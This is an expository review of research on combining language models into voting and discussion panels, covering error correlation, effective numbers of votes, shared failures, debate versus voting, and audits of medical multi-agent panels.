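The figure of 2.18 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. Each of these three datasets supplied 1,000 items labelled by 100 people each, and the label that most people chose counted as correct. In RewardBench, a fourth test with fixed correct answers, the models chose the better of two AI responses.

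| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Vote of nine models | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Expected from independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

To calculate the last row, Kohli estimated how often each model made each kind of mistake, then simulated models that made those mistakes independently. For the three datasets with human labels, the simulation also allowed for items on which people disagreed more. That kind of difficulty explained only 7 per cent of the 22-point gap on MNLI, or 13.5 per cent when Kohli divided the items more finely. The simulation would miss any items that are hard for models but not for people.

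On MNLI, all nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, while independent models would have been right about 99.98 per cent of the time. A user who treated unanimous answers as nearly certain would therefore be wrong on about one in eleven of them.

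The shared mistakes were also statistically biased towards "contradiction". The models wrongly gave that answer on about half of the 51 items they all missed, although contradictions made up only 16.5 per cent of the dataset. Voting doesn't remove this bias, because no model chose the correct answer on those items.

Changing the prompt wording, label order or temperature left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Kohli did not test role prompts, but says personas might change the correlations.

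Choosing models from different companies helped little. Pairs from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, 0.16. A panel of the best model from each company was worth only 1.93 votes.

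Even so, different models are more independent than copies of one model. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, including fact-checking and code review. Repeated answers from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, while the average correlation between openly available models from different families was about 0.6. These figures are not directly comparable with Kohli's, because Li and Hai estimated the correlation between the models' underlying tendencies to err, which is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. A vote over three answers from the same model barely improved on one answer. A specialist panel that runs on a single model has the same limitation unless its roles or evidence make the agents' errors differ.

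Kohli also tried to recover the lost accuracy by combining the models' answers in other ways. One method estimated each model's reliability from the pattern of agreement, and another gave more accurate models more weight. Neither closed more than 11 per cent of the gap between the vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if errors were independent on any dataset. A third method, which gave less weight to models with correlated errors, closed 20.6 per cent of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

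Kohli concludes that correlation is the obstacle and that no weighting scheme can overcome it. But giving all the weight to the best model is also a weighting scheme, and the table shows that it would have closed 46 per cent of the gap on SNLI. This overstates the best model's advantage, because Kohli identified it from the same items. Still, some of the loss comes from giving weaker models an equal vote.

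Estimates of the number of effective votes on other tasks range from about one to just over two and a half. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the errors of 21 judges, created by giving several models different prompts, on an online-shopping task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared trading signals from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The effective number for the forecasts is calculated from the published correlation.

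| Task | Answers combined | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Rough numerical estimates | 30 | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| Forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Trading signals | 3 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

Few studies have directly measured whether models make independent errors on clinical work. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) estimates how errors would accumulate when models check medical text, but takes the correlation between models' errors from general studies. The closest evidence comes from Turkmen and colleagues' tests on medical exam questions, where models from different companies also made many of the same errors. Exam questions leave out much of what could mislead a panel in a hospital, such as a colleague's mistaken note.

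### When people disagree about the right answer

The majority label is a doubtful standard for some of Kohli's items. On 28 of them, the two most popular labels tied, for example at 49 votes each, and the dataset's software broke the tie by the order in which it had stored them. A model that chose the other label counted as wrong, even though just as many people had chosen it. Reversing all 28 ties changed the panel's accuracy by at most 0.7 points, but many other items were nearly as divided. Of the 51 MNLI items that every model missed, 36 were in the third on which people disagreed most. On average, 35 per cent of people had chosen the panel's answer to those 51 items.

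But disputed labels do not explain most of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed on the label, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. On RewardBench, which does not rely on a majority label, they were worth 1.99.

Kohli reports that people are about twice as independent as the models, with panels of ten worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the 100 that people had given, which leaves out any habits a person would carry from one item to the next. The method also favours people, because the same 100 labels determine which answer counts as correct. The comparison suggests that people's errors overlap less, but it can't establish by how much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, well below the 0.77 it found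 for models.

A different standard is to ask how well a panel reproduces the whole spread of human opinion. If 60 people choose one label, 30 a second and 10 a third, a model that chooses the second is closer to human opinion than one that chooses the third, but both count as wrong against the majority. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared 32 models with the full spread on the same three datasets. The average squared distance between a random sample of m people and the full group of 100 is J/m, where J depends on how much people disagree. If the panel's squared distance is E, it is worth

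**J / E people**

By this measure, the main panel of 32 models was equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three datasets. If further models resembled those already on the panel, adding an unlimited number would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. Another panel of 32, tested on whether online comments were toxic, was equivalent to 1.5 people. Measured against the majority label, the main panel was equivalent to about two votes on each of the three datasets, so that stricter standard had made the models look somewhat more redundant than they were.

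Li, Yu and Li also measured how many different directions the models' errors took, and got higher figures of 4.2 to 6.5. But models can make different mistakes while their average remains far from human opinion, so varied errors alone do not show that a panel is accurate.

Some medical questions, such as whether a patient had a blood clot, usually have an answer that later tests can confirm. Good doctors may disagree on others, such as how urgently to treat someone or which of two reasonable cancer treatments to choose. If every agent disagrees with the reference answer on a question of the second kind, the panel may share a bias, or the reference may record only one of several acceptable opinions.

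### Stronger models share more mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 350 models, found that the overlap in errors grows as models improve. The study used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. It measured how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong option.

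On Helm, when two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from choosing randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. In one extreme case, models from Google and Writer, which have no publicly stated link between these products, chose the same option on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed. This agreement matters for voting because errors scattered across different options rarely form a majority.

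When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, but on Helm the difference was only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect. The published coefficients imply that, when both are wrong, two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy would agree about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Capable models from different companies may therefore make less varied errors than weaker models do.

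The questions may explain part of this overlap. Accurate models get the easy questions right, so their errors come from harder ones, which may contain one especially tempting wrong option. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, because good models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong. Either way, a panel given the same kinds of case would show the same overlap.

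Shared errors also make a model worse at checking another's work, as reviewers and chairs do on many panels. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, that model inflated the scores of less accurate ones because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

In a simulation of hiring, up to 20 employers each chose a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. With 20 employers, about a fifth of applicants received no interviews. If the rankings had been random, fewer than one in 100 would have received none. The result shows that a second model gives little protection to a person the first has misjudged, but it does not measure unfairness, because some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

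### Cases that every model gets wrong

A panel that selects one of its members' answers cannot be right when all of those answers are wrong. This applies to a majority vote, a weighted vote, and any program that picks the best member for each case. If β is the co-failure rate, the share of cases on which every member is wrong, then

**accuracy ≤ 1 − β**

Chen (2026) measured how often every model gets the same problem wrong in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, which covers 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. Because there were so few problems, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. The best single model solved 83.6 per cent of the problems, and at least one model solved 94.8 per cent, so always picking a correct answer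 when any model had one would have added at most 11.2 percentage points.

Developers often use the average correlation between pairs of models to decide whether to combine them. Chen proves that this average does not determine the co-failure rate, using an example equivalent to the following two panels, each with three agents answering four questions.

| Question | Agents wrong on panel A | Agents wrong on panel B |
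|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |

On both panels, each agent misses two questions and each pair of agents shares exactly one miss, as independent agents would on average. Every pairwise correlation is zero, so the formula gives both panels three effective votes. But panel A always has at least one member with the right answer, while panel B has none on question 4. Pairwise figures measure how often two agents fail together, but not whether the third fails at the same time.

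The example also shows that a low co-failure rate does not guarantee an accurate majority vote. Panel A could be right every time if a correct answer were always selected from its members' answers, but its majority is right on only one question, compared with three for Panel B.

Statistical models that rely on pairwise correlations can underestimate how often all the language models in a pool fail on the same problem. In Chen's study, one such model predicted that all 67 language models would fail on 2.1 per cent of the mathematics problems, about two-fifths of the actual figure. Turkmen and colleagues found that the same type of model fitted the errors of their 12 language models well. The two findings may be compatible, since Chen found no underestimate with two language models and a growing one as more were added.

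Question format also matters. Each of 130 multiple-choice science questions got a correct answer from at least one of the 52 models that had answered them all. Chen then removed the answer options from the same set of questions and gave them to 18 models. All 18 failed the same 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, or 12.7 per cent. The two groups of models differed in size, but accuracy also fell from 66 to 51 per cent among the 11 models that took both versions. Five other models graded the free answers, and the share of questions that every model failed ranged from 3.8 to 24.1 per cent depending on how many graders had to accept an answer.

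Multiple-choice questions hide gaps in knowledge that models share, because at least one model in a large pool is likely to guess correctly. Doctors usually have no list of four diagnoses to choose from, so multiple-choice medical exams probably underestimate how often an entire panel would miss the right one. The tumour-board study, which supplied no options, found that all three GPT-5 specialists differed from the real board in 11 of 100 cases.

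The ceiling does not apply to every panel. An average of numerical estimates can be right even when every estimate is wrong, if some are too high and others too low. A discussion can also produce an answer that no member began with. In the invented case of the breathless woman, one agent might start with heart failure and another with pneumonia, then settle on a clot after combining the swollen calf with the clear X-ray. A chair that writes its own diagnosis can also give an answer that no member proposed, but it could replace a right answer with a wrong one.

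### Better than the average member, worse than the best

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. The results illustrate the benefits and limits of voting.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote | 84.3% |
| Best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% |
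| At least one model right | 98.4% |

The majority vote did almost 10 points better than the average model, as calculated from the published scores, and 6 points worse than the best. It would have ranked fifth among the 15. If the models had made independent errors at the same rates, their majority would have been right at least about 98 per cent of the time. The vote fell short of that because the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

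Majority voting helps a great deal when the alternative is picking one of the 15 models at random. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows that Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best model.

Beating the average member is easier. When a panel averages numerical estimates, the squared error of the result can never exceed the average squared error of its members. Suppose the right urgency rating is 70 and two agents give 50 and 66. Their squared errors are 400 and 16, which average 208. The average rating of 58 has a squared error of 144, which is better than 208 but much worse than the second agent's 16. Voting doesn't guarantee this, but it often beats the average member too.

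Panels less often beat their best member. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) tested thousands of three-model panels. On MMLU-Pro, a broad and difficult exam, a majority vote beat the strongest member in 10 per cent of panels. It did so in 5 per cent on a test of common misconceptions and in fewer than 1 per cent on questions that require several facts. Chen tested all 455 trios of 15 models, and on hard questions the trios' votes scored, on average, about 10 points lower than their best members.

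Large differences in quality cause much of this loss, since two weak models can outvote a strong one. When Chen used only models of similar accuracy, a vote of three different models beat a vote of three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. In *SynthAVE*, the 21 judges were worth only 2.6 independent votes, yet together they outperformed every individual judge. A panel with a low effective number of votes can therefore still improve on its members, but by a limited amount.

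A developer needs cases with known answers to identify the best model. In the Colombian test, the models ranked much the same across ten areas of law, so a modest sample of cases might have been enough to find the best one. A vote offers some protection against choosing a poor model when several are about equally good, or when nobody has checked them on the task.

Only two of the five questions that all 15 models missed look clearly like evidence of a shared tendency. The correct answers to those two were "both" and "none", and the models tended to choose a specific option instead. Of the other three questions, one referred to a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree.

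### Finding shared errors without an answer key

When two agents agree, nothing in their answers shows whether they are both right or both wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, published in November, studied pairs of models that judged whether claims were true. They define false agreement as both models accepting a claim that is false. Rearranging the formula for error correlation gives its rate:

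**false agreement = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. If both are 30 per cent and r is 0.36, 16.6 per cent of false claims are accepted by both models. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 14.5 per cent. If r stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 20 per cent of false claims, it falls to 9.8 per cent. Improving the models' accuracy can therefore reduce shared error more than modestly increasing their variety.

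Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 openly available models, training simple classifiers, called probes, to judge each claim from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

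Their first method for detecting shared errors uses pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. Counting these cases gives a minimum rate at which the models agree on something false.

The method misses models that are consistently wrong. Suppose two agents consider the claims "this woman needs a scan today" and "this woman does not need a scan today". If they accept both, the contradiction exposes the mistake. If the word "anxious" has misled them both, they will probably reject the first claim and accept the second, the same answers they would correctly give for a patient who can wait. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that both models in a pair accepted in their answers were false, but contradictions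 could prove only 2 to 11 per cent false.

The counterfactual swap also needs no answer key, but it can't reveal an error that the panel makes in both versions of a case.

A second method ranks the claims that both models accept by how likely they are to be false. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of both models and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a shared error above a correct agreement. With the first type of probe, the AUC was 0.82 when the detector was trained on similar claims, but only about 0.65 on unfamiliar datasets. A simpler score, based on how close the less certain probe was to changing its answer, had an AUC of 0.71 or 0.77 depending on the type of probe, and needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes.

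Reading both models together gave no advantage over reading the better one alone. Probes trained only to tell true claims from false ones did better still, with an AUC of 0.90 on the shared errors of the weaker probes. All these methods need access to a model's internal activity, which vendors of closed models do not normally provide. A hospital using closed models would have to rely on contradictions, counterfactual swaps and its own cases with known outcomes.

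## Does discussion correct errors or suppress dissent?

When agents agree after a discussion, they may have corrected one another's mistakes, or those that were right may have given in. Experiments that score a panel before and after discussion find little correction on average. Most of the gain over a single agent comes from collecting several answers and voting on them, and further rounds of discussion often lower accuracy. In medical panels, agents mostly repeat their first opinions, and a few lines of instruction to the chair can determine whether a patient has immediate surgery.

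### The vote before the discussion

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured the effects of voting and discussion separately. Five copies of one small model answered each question independently, and their majority vote served as the baseline without discussion. The copies then read one another's answers, revised their own over two, three or five rounds, and voted again. In one version each copy read all the others' answers, in another each read only some of them, and in a third a central agent combined the answers after each round, much as a chair does. The seven tests included arithmetic, professional medicine, formal logic and common sense.

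| Accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, all seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | Llama-3.1-8B, all seven tests | Llama-3.1-8B, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 78.7 | 62.0 | 74.4 |
| Vote of five, no discussion | 76.9 | 79.4 | 72.4 | 82.0 |
| Everyone reads everyone, two rounds | 73.8 | 80.5 | 69.3 | 78.7 |
| Everyone reads everyone, five rounds | 70.5 | 80.5 | 67.6 | 74.6 |
| Central agent, two rounds | 65.5 | 81.6 | 60.9 | 69.5 |
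| Central agent, five rounds | 66.7 | 81.3 | 56.7 | 58.5 |

No form of discussion matched the simple vote on average across the seven tests. With Qwen, the gap comes from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99 per cent of the time and the discussions only 43 to 84 per cent. On the other six tests, the vote averaged 73.2 per cent and two rounds in which each agent read all the others' responses averaged 73.4, so this form of discussion made almost no difference. With Llama, the vote stayed about 2 percentage points ahead of the best form of discussion even without arithmetic.

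On the medical questions, Qwen became slightly more accurate with every form of discussion. Judging by the scores, the set had 272 questions, so Qwen answered three to six more correctly. Llama became less accurate with every form of discussion. With a central agent, its accuracy fell each round, and after five rounds it was much lower than that of one agent working alone.

Choi and colleagues also gave Qwen agents different personas, including a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer. On the medical questions, the team's vote was right 82.4 per cent of the time before discussion and 84.2 per cent after two rounds in which each agent read all the others' responses, a gain of five correct answers. They take this as a sign that varied roles may make discussion more useful. With a central agent, the team did worse than its first vote.

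### Why discussion can leave the average unchanged

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues treat an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. Suppose an agent has a count of a for the right answer and b for all the wrong ones. It gives the right answer with probability p = a / (a + b). In each round it reads n answers, its own included, and adds them to its counts. If c of the n answers are right, its new probability of being right is

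**p′ = (a + c) / (a + b + n)**

If the agents it reads are on average as likely to be right as it is, the expected value of c is np. Since a equals p(a + b), the expected new probability is

**(p(a + b) + np) / (a + b + n) = p**

For example, an agent with counts of 6 and 4 is right with probability 0.6. If it reads five answers and all are right, the probability rises to 0.73, and if only one is right it falls to 0.47. On average, though, three of the five are right, so the expected probability stays at 0.6. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value a martingale.

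The result depends on the condition about the other agents, which holds when the agents are identical and all read one another. If they differ in strength, reading one another should improve the weaker agents and make the stronger ones worse. Choi and colleagues extend the argument to these mixed panels by showing that a combined measure of the group's belief is still a martingale.

The model also assumes, less obviously, that every answer adds one count, whatever reasons come with it. Advocates of panels hope that a specialist who points to the swollen calf will change more minds than one who just repeats "anxious". The model leaves this possibility out, so it can't show that good arguments have no effect. In the experiments, which are more informative, the five agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as it would if right and wrong answers were about equally persuasive.

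Discussion can make the panel's vote less accurate even if the agents' average accuracy stays the same. In the earlier example of Condorcet's theorem, five independent agents were each right 70 per cent of the time, but their majority vote was right 84 per cent of the time. If discussion makes such agents unanimous without raising their average accuracy, the panel's vote will be right only 70 per cent of the time.

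Choi and colleagues then changed the rules so that agents kept any correct answer they gave but could still change wrong ones. On the medical questions, Qwen's accuracy after five rounds rose to 89.0 per cent, 26 more correct answers than the original vote. At least one agent had therefore given the correct answer in many cases that the panel got wrong. But this rule requires the answer key. When agents instead kept an answer only if it matched the majority, accuracy on the medical questions was 80.9 per cent, barely above the 80.5 per cent of ordinary discussion.

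### Ending with a vote or with consensus

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of ending a discussion. Three agents with automatically written expert personas, all running on Llama 3 8B, discussed questions from six tests. Under the consensus rules, they worked on a shared answer until more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them agreed. Under the voting rules, they talked for three rounds and then voted on the proposed answers.

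Consensus scored 2.8 points higher than voting on average across three tests of knowledge, while voting scored 13.2 points higher across three tests of reasoning. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus makes several agents check the same facts, while voting lets them follow different lines of reasoning. They recommend choosing the decision rule to suit the task, but a diagnosis needs both knowledge and reasoning.

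The advantage of voting also varied by task. It was 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension and only 0.2 on StrategyQA, which tests multi-step reasoning. On the mysteries, the small model had trouble following instructions under the consensus rules. The larger Llama 3 70B had no such trouble, and voting's large advantage disappeared. In reading comprehension, voting did better when the text contained the answer, and consensus did better when it did not.

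Consensus may do better than voting on knowledge tests partly because the discussions are shorter. Panels took 1.42 rounds on average to reach consensus and 3.38 when they voted. In a separate experiment on StrategyQA, accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds of discussion before voting, apart from a rise at the tenth round. Adding agents tended to raise accuracy slightly. With the 70B model, discussion beat a single agent's step-by-step reasoning in only a few cases.

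In another experiment, the researchers asked the agents whether they wanted to challenge the answer a panel had settled on. Agents that could read the discussion challenged it less often than agents that saw only the answer. The rate was about 10 per cent lower overall and 60 per cent lower on StrategyQA. But the challenges did not improve the answers, and on the reasoning tests they made about 3 per cent of the answers worse.

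All these models date from 2024. In the 2026 comparison by Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, specialist consultation failed to beat a vote over five answers, which gives some reason to think the pattern holds for newer models. A large audit of medical panels is even more recent.

### Inside six medical panels

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined what agents do during discussions. The study has since been revised to cover newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. It tested six systems: MAC, MDAgents, ColaCare, MedAgents, HealthcareAgent and ReConcile. In ColaCare and MedAgents, specialists review a joint report. In HealthcareAgent, safety reviewers check a general doctor's analysis. In ReConcile, a round-table discussion ends with a vote weighted by confidence. Each system ran on four models for text questions and four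 for questions about medical images, and every agent in a panel ran on the same model. There were six sets of about 100 questions, for a total of 14,400 cases.

The gains over a single model were small and uneven. Of the 144 comparisons between a panel and the same model working alone, the panel did better in 57, worse in 70 and tied in 17. Across all questions, the models alone were right 73.7 per cent of the time, while the six systems ranged from 70.2 per cent for HealthcareAgent to 74.3 per cent for MAC and ColaCare. MDAgents sent about four-fifths of the questions to one agent, so its score of 74.0 per cent is weak evidence about the effect of discussion.

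The effect depended on the model and the test. With Gemini 3 Flash, all six panels scored 3 to 7 points higher than the single model on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult exam questions. With GPT-5.2, all six scored 5 to 10 points lower than the single model on PubMedQA, which asks what a research abstract shows. GPT-5.2 alone also had a higher total score than any of the six panels using it.

To find out what went wrong, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 suggest types of failure from 720 transcripts, which two clinical experts combined into a list of ten. An auditor agent running on Gemini 3 Flash read each discussion at fixed steps and flagged any of these failures, without affecting the panel. Before the full audit, doctors checked 20 of the auditor's flags for each failure. The table shows how often the auditor flagged each failure at least once in a case, and how many of the 20 flags the doctors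 rejected.

| Failure | Cases flagged | Flags rejected, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating first views | 98.42% | 3 |
| Not using specialist knowledge | 42.73% | 8 |
| Deferring to authority | 28.76% | 7 |
| Assigning roles that do not fit the case | 22.71% | 1 |
| Reversing a conclusion without new information | 18.53% | 4 |
| Misreading or inventing findings | 16.63% | 7 |
| Leaving conflicts unresolved | 9.33% | 6 |
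| Overlooking contradictory reasons for one answer | 5.48% | 3 |
| Losing a correct minority view | 5.11% | 6 |
| Ignoring the image or the question | 4.59% | 3 |

The auditor flagged repetition in nearly every case, which fits the flat accuracy that Choi and colleagues observed. Repetition isn't always a fault, because an agent that was right the first time may have nothing to add. On the licensing-exam questions, three of the four models were right more than 90 per cent of the time on their own. Because the flag is so common, readers can't use it to tell good discussions from bad ones. It does show that later agents who agree have rarely taken a fresh look at the evidence.

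Some of the agents flagged for not using specialist knowledge had no specialty. MAC and ReConcile tell all their agents to act as general medical experts, and the auditor judged whether their answers had enough clinical depth. The highest rate, 91.44 per cent, was in HealthcareAgent, which consists of a general doctor and safety reviewers. The figure of 42.73 per cent therefore includes generalist agents and doesn't measure how often specialists failed to reason like specialists. The problem also occurred in specialist panels. MedAgents recruited a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but no pathologist, to interpret a microscope slide of the cervix.

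Deferring to authority means accepting an answer because of the title of the agent that gave it. In one case about a pelvic scan, two specialists kept to one answer, but the agent writing the summary adopted the answer of the agent labelled "Radiology" without checking the image. In another case, a radiology agent correctly saw that the ventricles of a brain were enlarged, but the summary used the answer of the two agents that called them normal. A rule that always favoured the relevant specialist would have prevented the second error, but it would have allowed the first panel to accept the radiology agent's answer without checking the image.

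The loss of a correct minority is the most direct evidence of suppressed dissent. It occurred in 5.11 per cent of audited cases, a rate that looks low partly because those cases include ones in which every agent agreed or the majority was right. The risk to a correct dissenter would be the number of losses divided by the number of cases in which a minority was right and the majority wrong. At the steps where agents combined their answers, the rate of loss rose from about 4 per cent in the first round to between 17 and 19 per cent in the second and third. Deference to authority also rose, from 35 per cent of first summaries to 69 per cent of third summaries.

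Zhu and colleagues interpret the rise in deference as a sign that later summaries rely on earlier discussion instead of the case. But most of the systems continue only while the agents disagree, so the cases that reach a third round are the disputed ones. The rates might therefore rise even if discussion didn't change how agents treat one another. Following the same cases from round to round would distinguish the two explanations.

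In one published example, discussion made an answer worse. An agent looking at a pathology image chose the correct option but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this description, and the panel unanimously agreed on a wrong answer. In a more useful discussion, about a trial of breathing-tube placement in a helicopter, a reviewer objected that 30 attempts were too few to dismiss two tubes placed in the gullet. This objection about the evidence changed the course of the discussion. The audit counts only failures, so it does not show how often such corrections happen.

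### How far to trust the auditor

In the doctors' check, three clinical experts judged each of the 200 flags, and the majority rejected 48 of them, or 24 per cent. The experts also read 200 steps that the auditor had passed and found six failures. The auditor therefore tends to report too many failures, especially those that call for judgement.

If the doctors rejected the same share of flags throughout the audit, the rate of deference to authority would fall from 29 to about 19 per cent, failure to use specialist knowledge from 43 to 26 per cent, and loss of a correct minority from 5.1 to 3.6 per cent. Repetition would fall from 87 to about 74 per cent of audited steps but remain very common.

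These corrections are rough. A case counts if even one of its flags is valid, so the rates for whole cases may fall less than this. The sample is also small, so with 12 of 20 flags upheld, the true share of valid flags for specialist knowledge could be from about 36 to 81 per cent.

The true rates could be higher if the auditor missed failures. The doctors found no lost minorities in the 20 unflagged steps they checked for that failure, but a sample of 20 could easily contain none even if one in every 20 unflagged steps had one. Because the auditor flagged so few cases, misses at that rate would roughly double the total. The doctors agreed only moderately with each other about authority and lost minorities, so a better auditor would not fully settle how common these failures are.

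### How the chair changes the decision

Unlike the audit, the spine-surgery experiment by Bai and colleagues can show what would have happened under a different chair, because it changed only the instructions for the chair and its deputy. It used 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck puts pressure on the spinal cord. The reports and risk assessments were generated once, and every chair received the same text. Each version of the instructions ran three times per case, for 60 runs each.

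| | No persona | Consultative | Autocratic | Avoidant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate now | 57% | 52% | 93% | 2% |
| Do more tests first | 42% | 48% | 7% | 95% |
| Surgery intended, now or later | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Cases in which all three runs agree | 50% | 40% | 85% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 25% | 25% | 81% | 86% |

Nearly every ruling still led towards surgery, so the personas mainly changed its timing, which can matter a great deal to a patient with a compressed spinal cord. The effects went in the same direction when the researchers reworded the instructions or ran the chair and deputy on a different model, though these checks covered only ten of the cases.

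The autocratic and avoidant chairs' repeated rulings agreed more often than the neutral chair's, but these personas reduced noise mostly by pushing nearly every case to the same side. The autocratic chair's three rulings matched in 85 per cent of cases, barely more than the 81 per cent expected by chance. The neutral chair's matched in only 50 per cent of cases, but this was twice the rate expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.31 for the neutral and avoidant chairs and 0.20 for the autocratic one.

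One patient, a 75-year-old man, had increasing trouble walking, signs of excess fluid in the brain and a compressed spinal cord in his neck. The neutral chair recommended surgery in one run, treatment without surgery in another and more tests in a third. The autocratic chair chose neck surgery all three times and never mentioned the fluid. A user who saw only the rulings would have had more confidence in the autocratic chair because it was consistent, despite this omission. The man's real doctors also operated on his neck first, but his walking kept getting worse over the following year, and they then implanted a shunt to drain the fluid.

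The deputy also dissented less under an autocratic chair, raising 1.0 objections per run compared with 3.4 under the neutral one. Its instructions told it to soften its disagreement in front of an autocratic director, so the drop was not spontaneous. When the instructions described only the chair's personality, the deputy still raised 3.0 objections per run. The chair nevertheless chose immediate surgery in 77.5 per cent of runs, so its persona shifted the decision even when the deputy objected.

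With the consultative chair, objections rose to 6.2 per run, but the share of immediate operations stayed close to the neutral chair's. The consultative chair's instructions required it to respond to reasonable objections and revise its plan where they had merit. More dissent had no detectable effect on the decisions overall, though 20 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Bai and colleagues did not grade the rulings, so it is unknown which chair was right most often.

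### Ways to protect a correct minority

Developers can keep objections visible by giving them to the chair separately from the transcript. In the spine department, the program gave the chair a list of the neurologist's warnings that were relevant to the decision. Even the autocratic chair acted on 76 per cent of the listed warnings, although it left 72 per cent of all warnings unaddressed. This comparison is biased in the list's favour because the listed warnings were also more important. The list also depends on the judgement of whoever compiles it. The 75-year-old's brain condition was not on the list because the neurologist agent had classed it as a separate problem.

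Another option is to hide which agent gave each answer, so that the chair cannot prefer the "radiologist's" answer because of its title. The audit offers only indirect evidence on this. MAC and ReConcile give all their agents the same general role, and they scored 74.3 and 73.6 per cent, similar to the specialist teams. Hiding titles would also remove useful information in some cases, for instance if only one agent was given the scan.

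Developers can also add an agent whose task is to disagree. Bai and colleagues cite a 2025 study, *Silence is Not Consensus*, as evidence that agents on medical panels converge too early without such an agent. General instructions to be critical seem less useful. When Kaesberg and colleagues told all their agents to question earlier answers and propose new ones, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by only 1.1 points, and the gain was not reliable.

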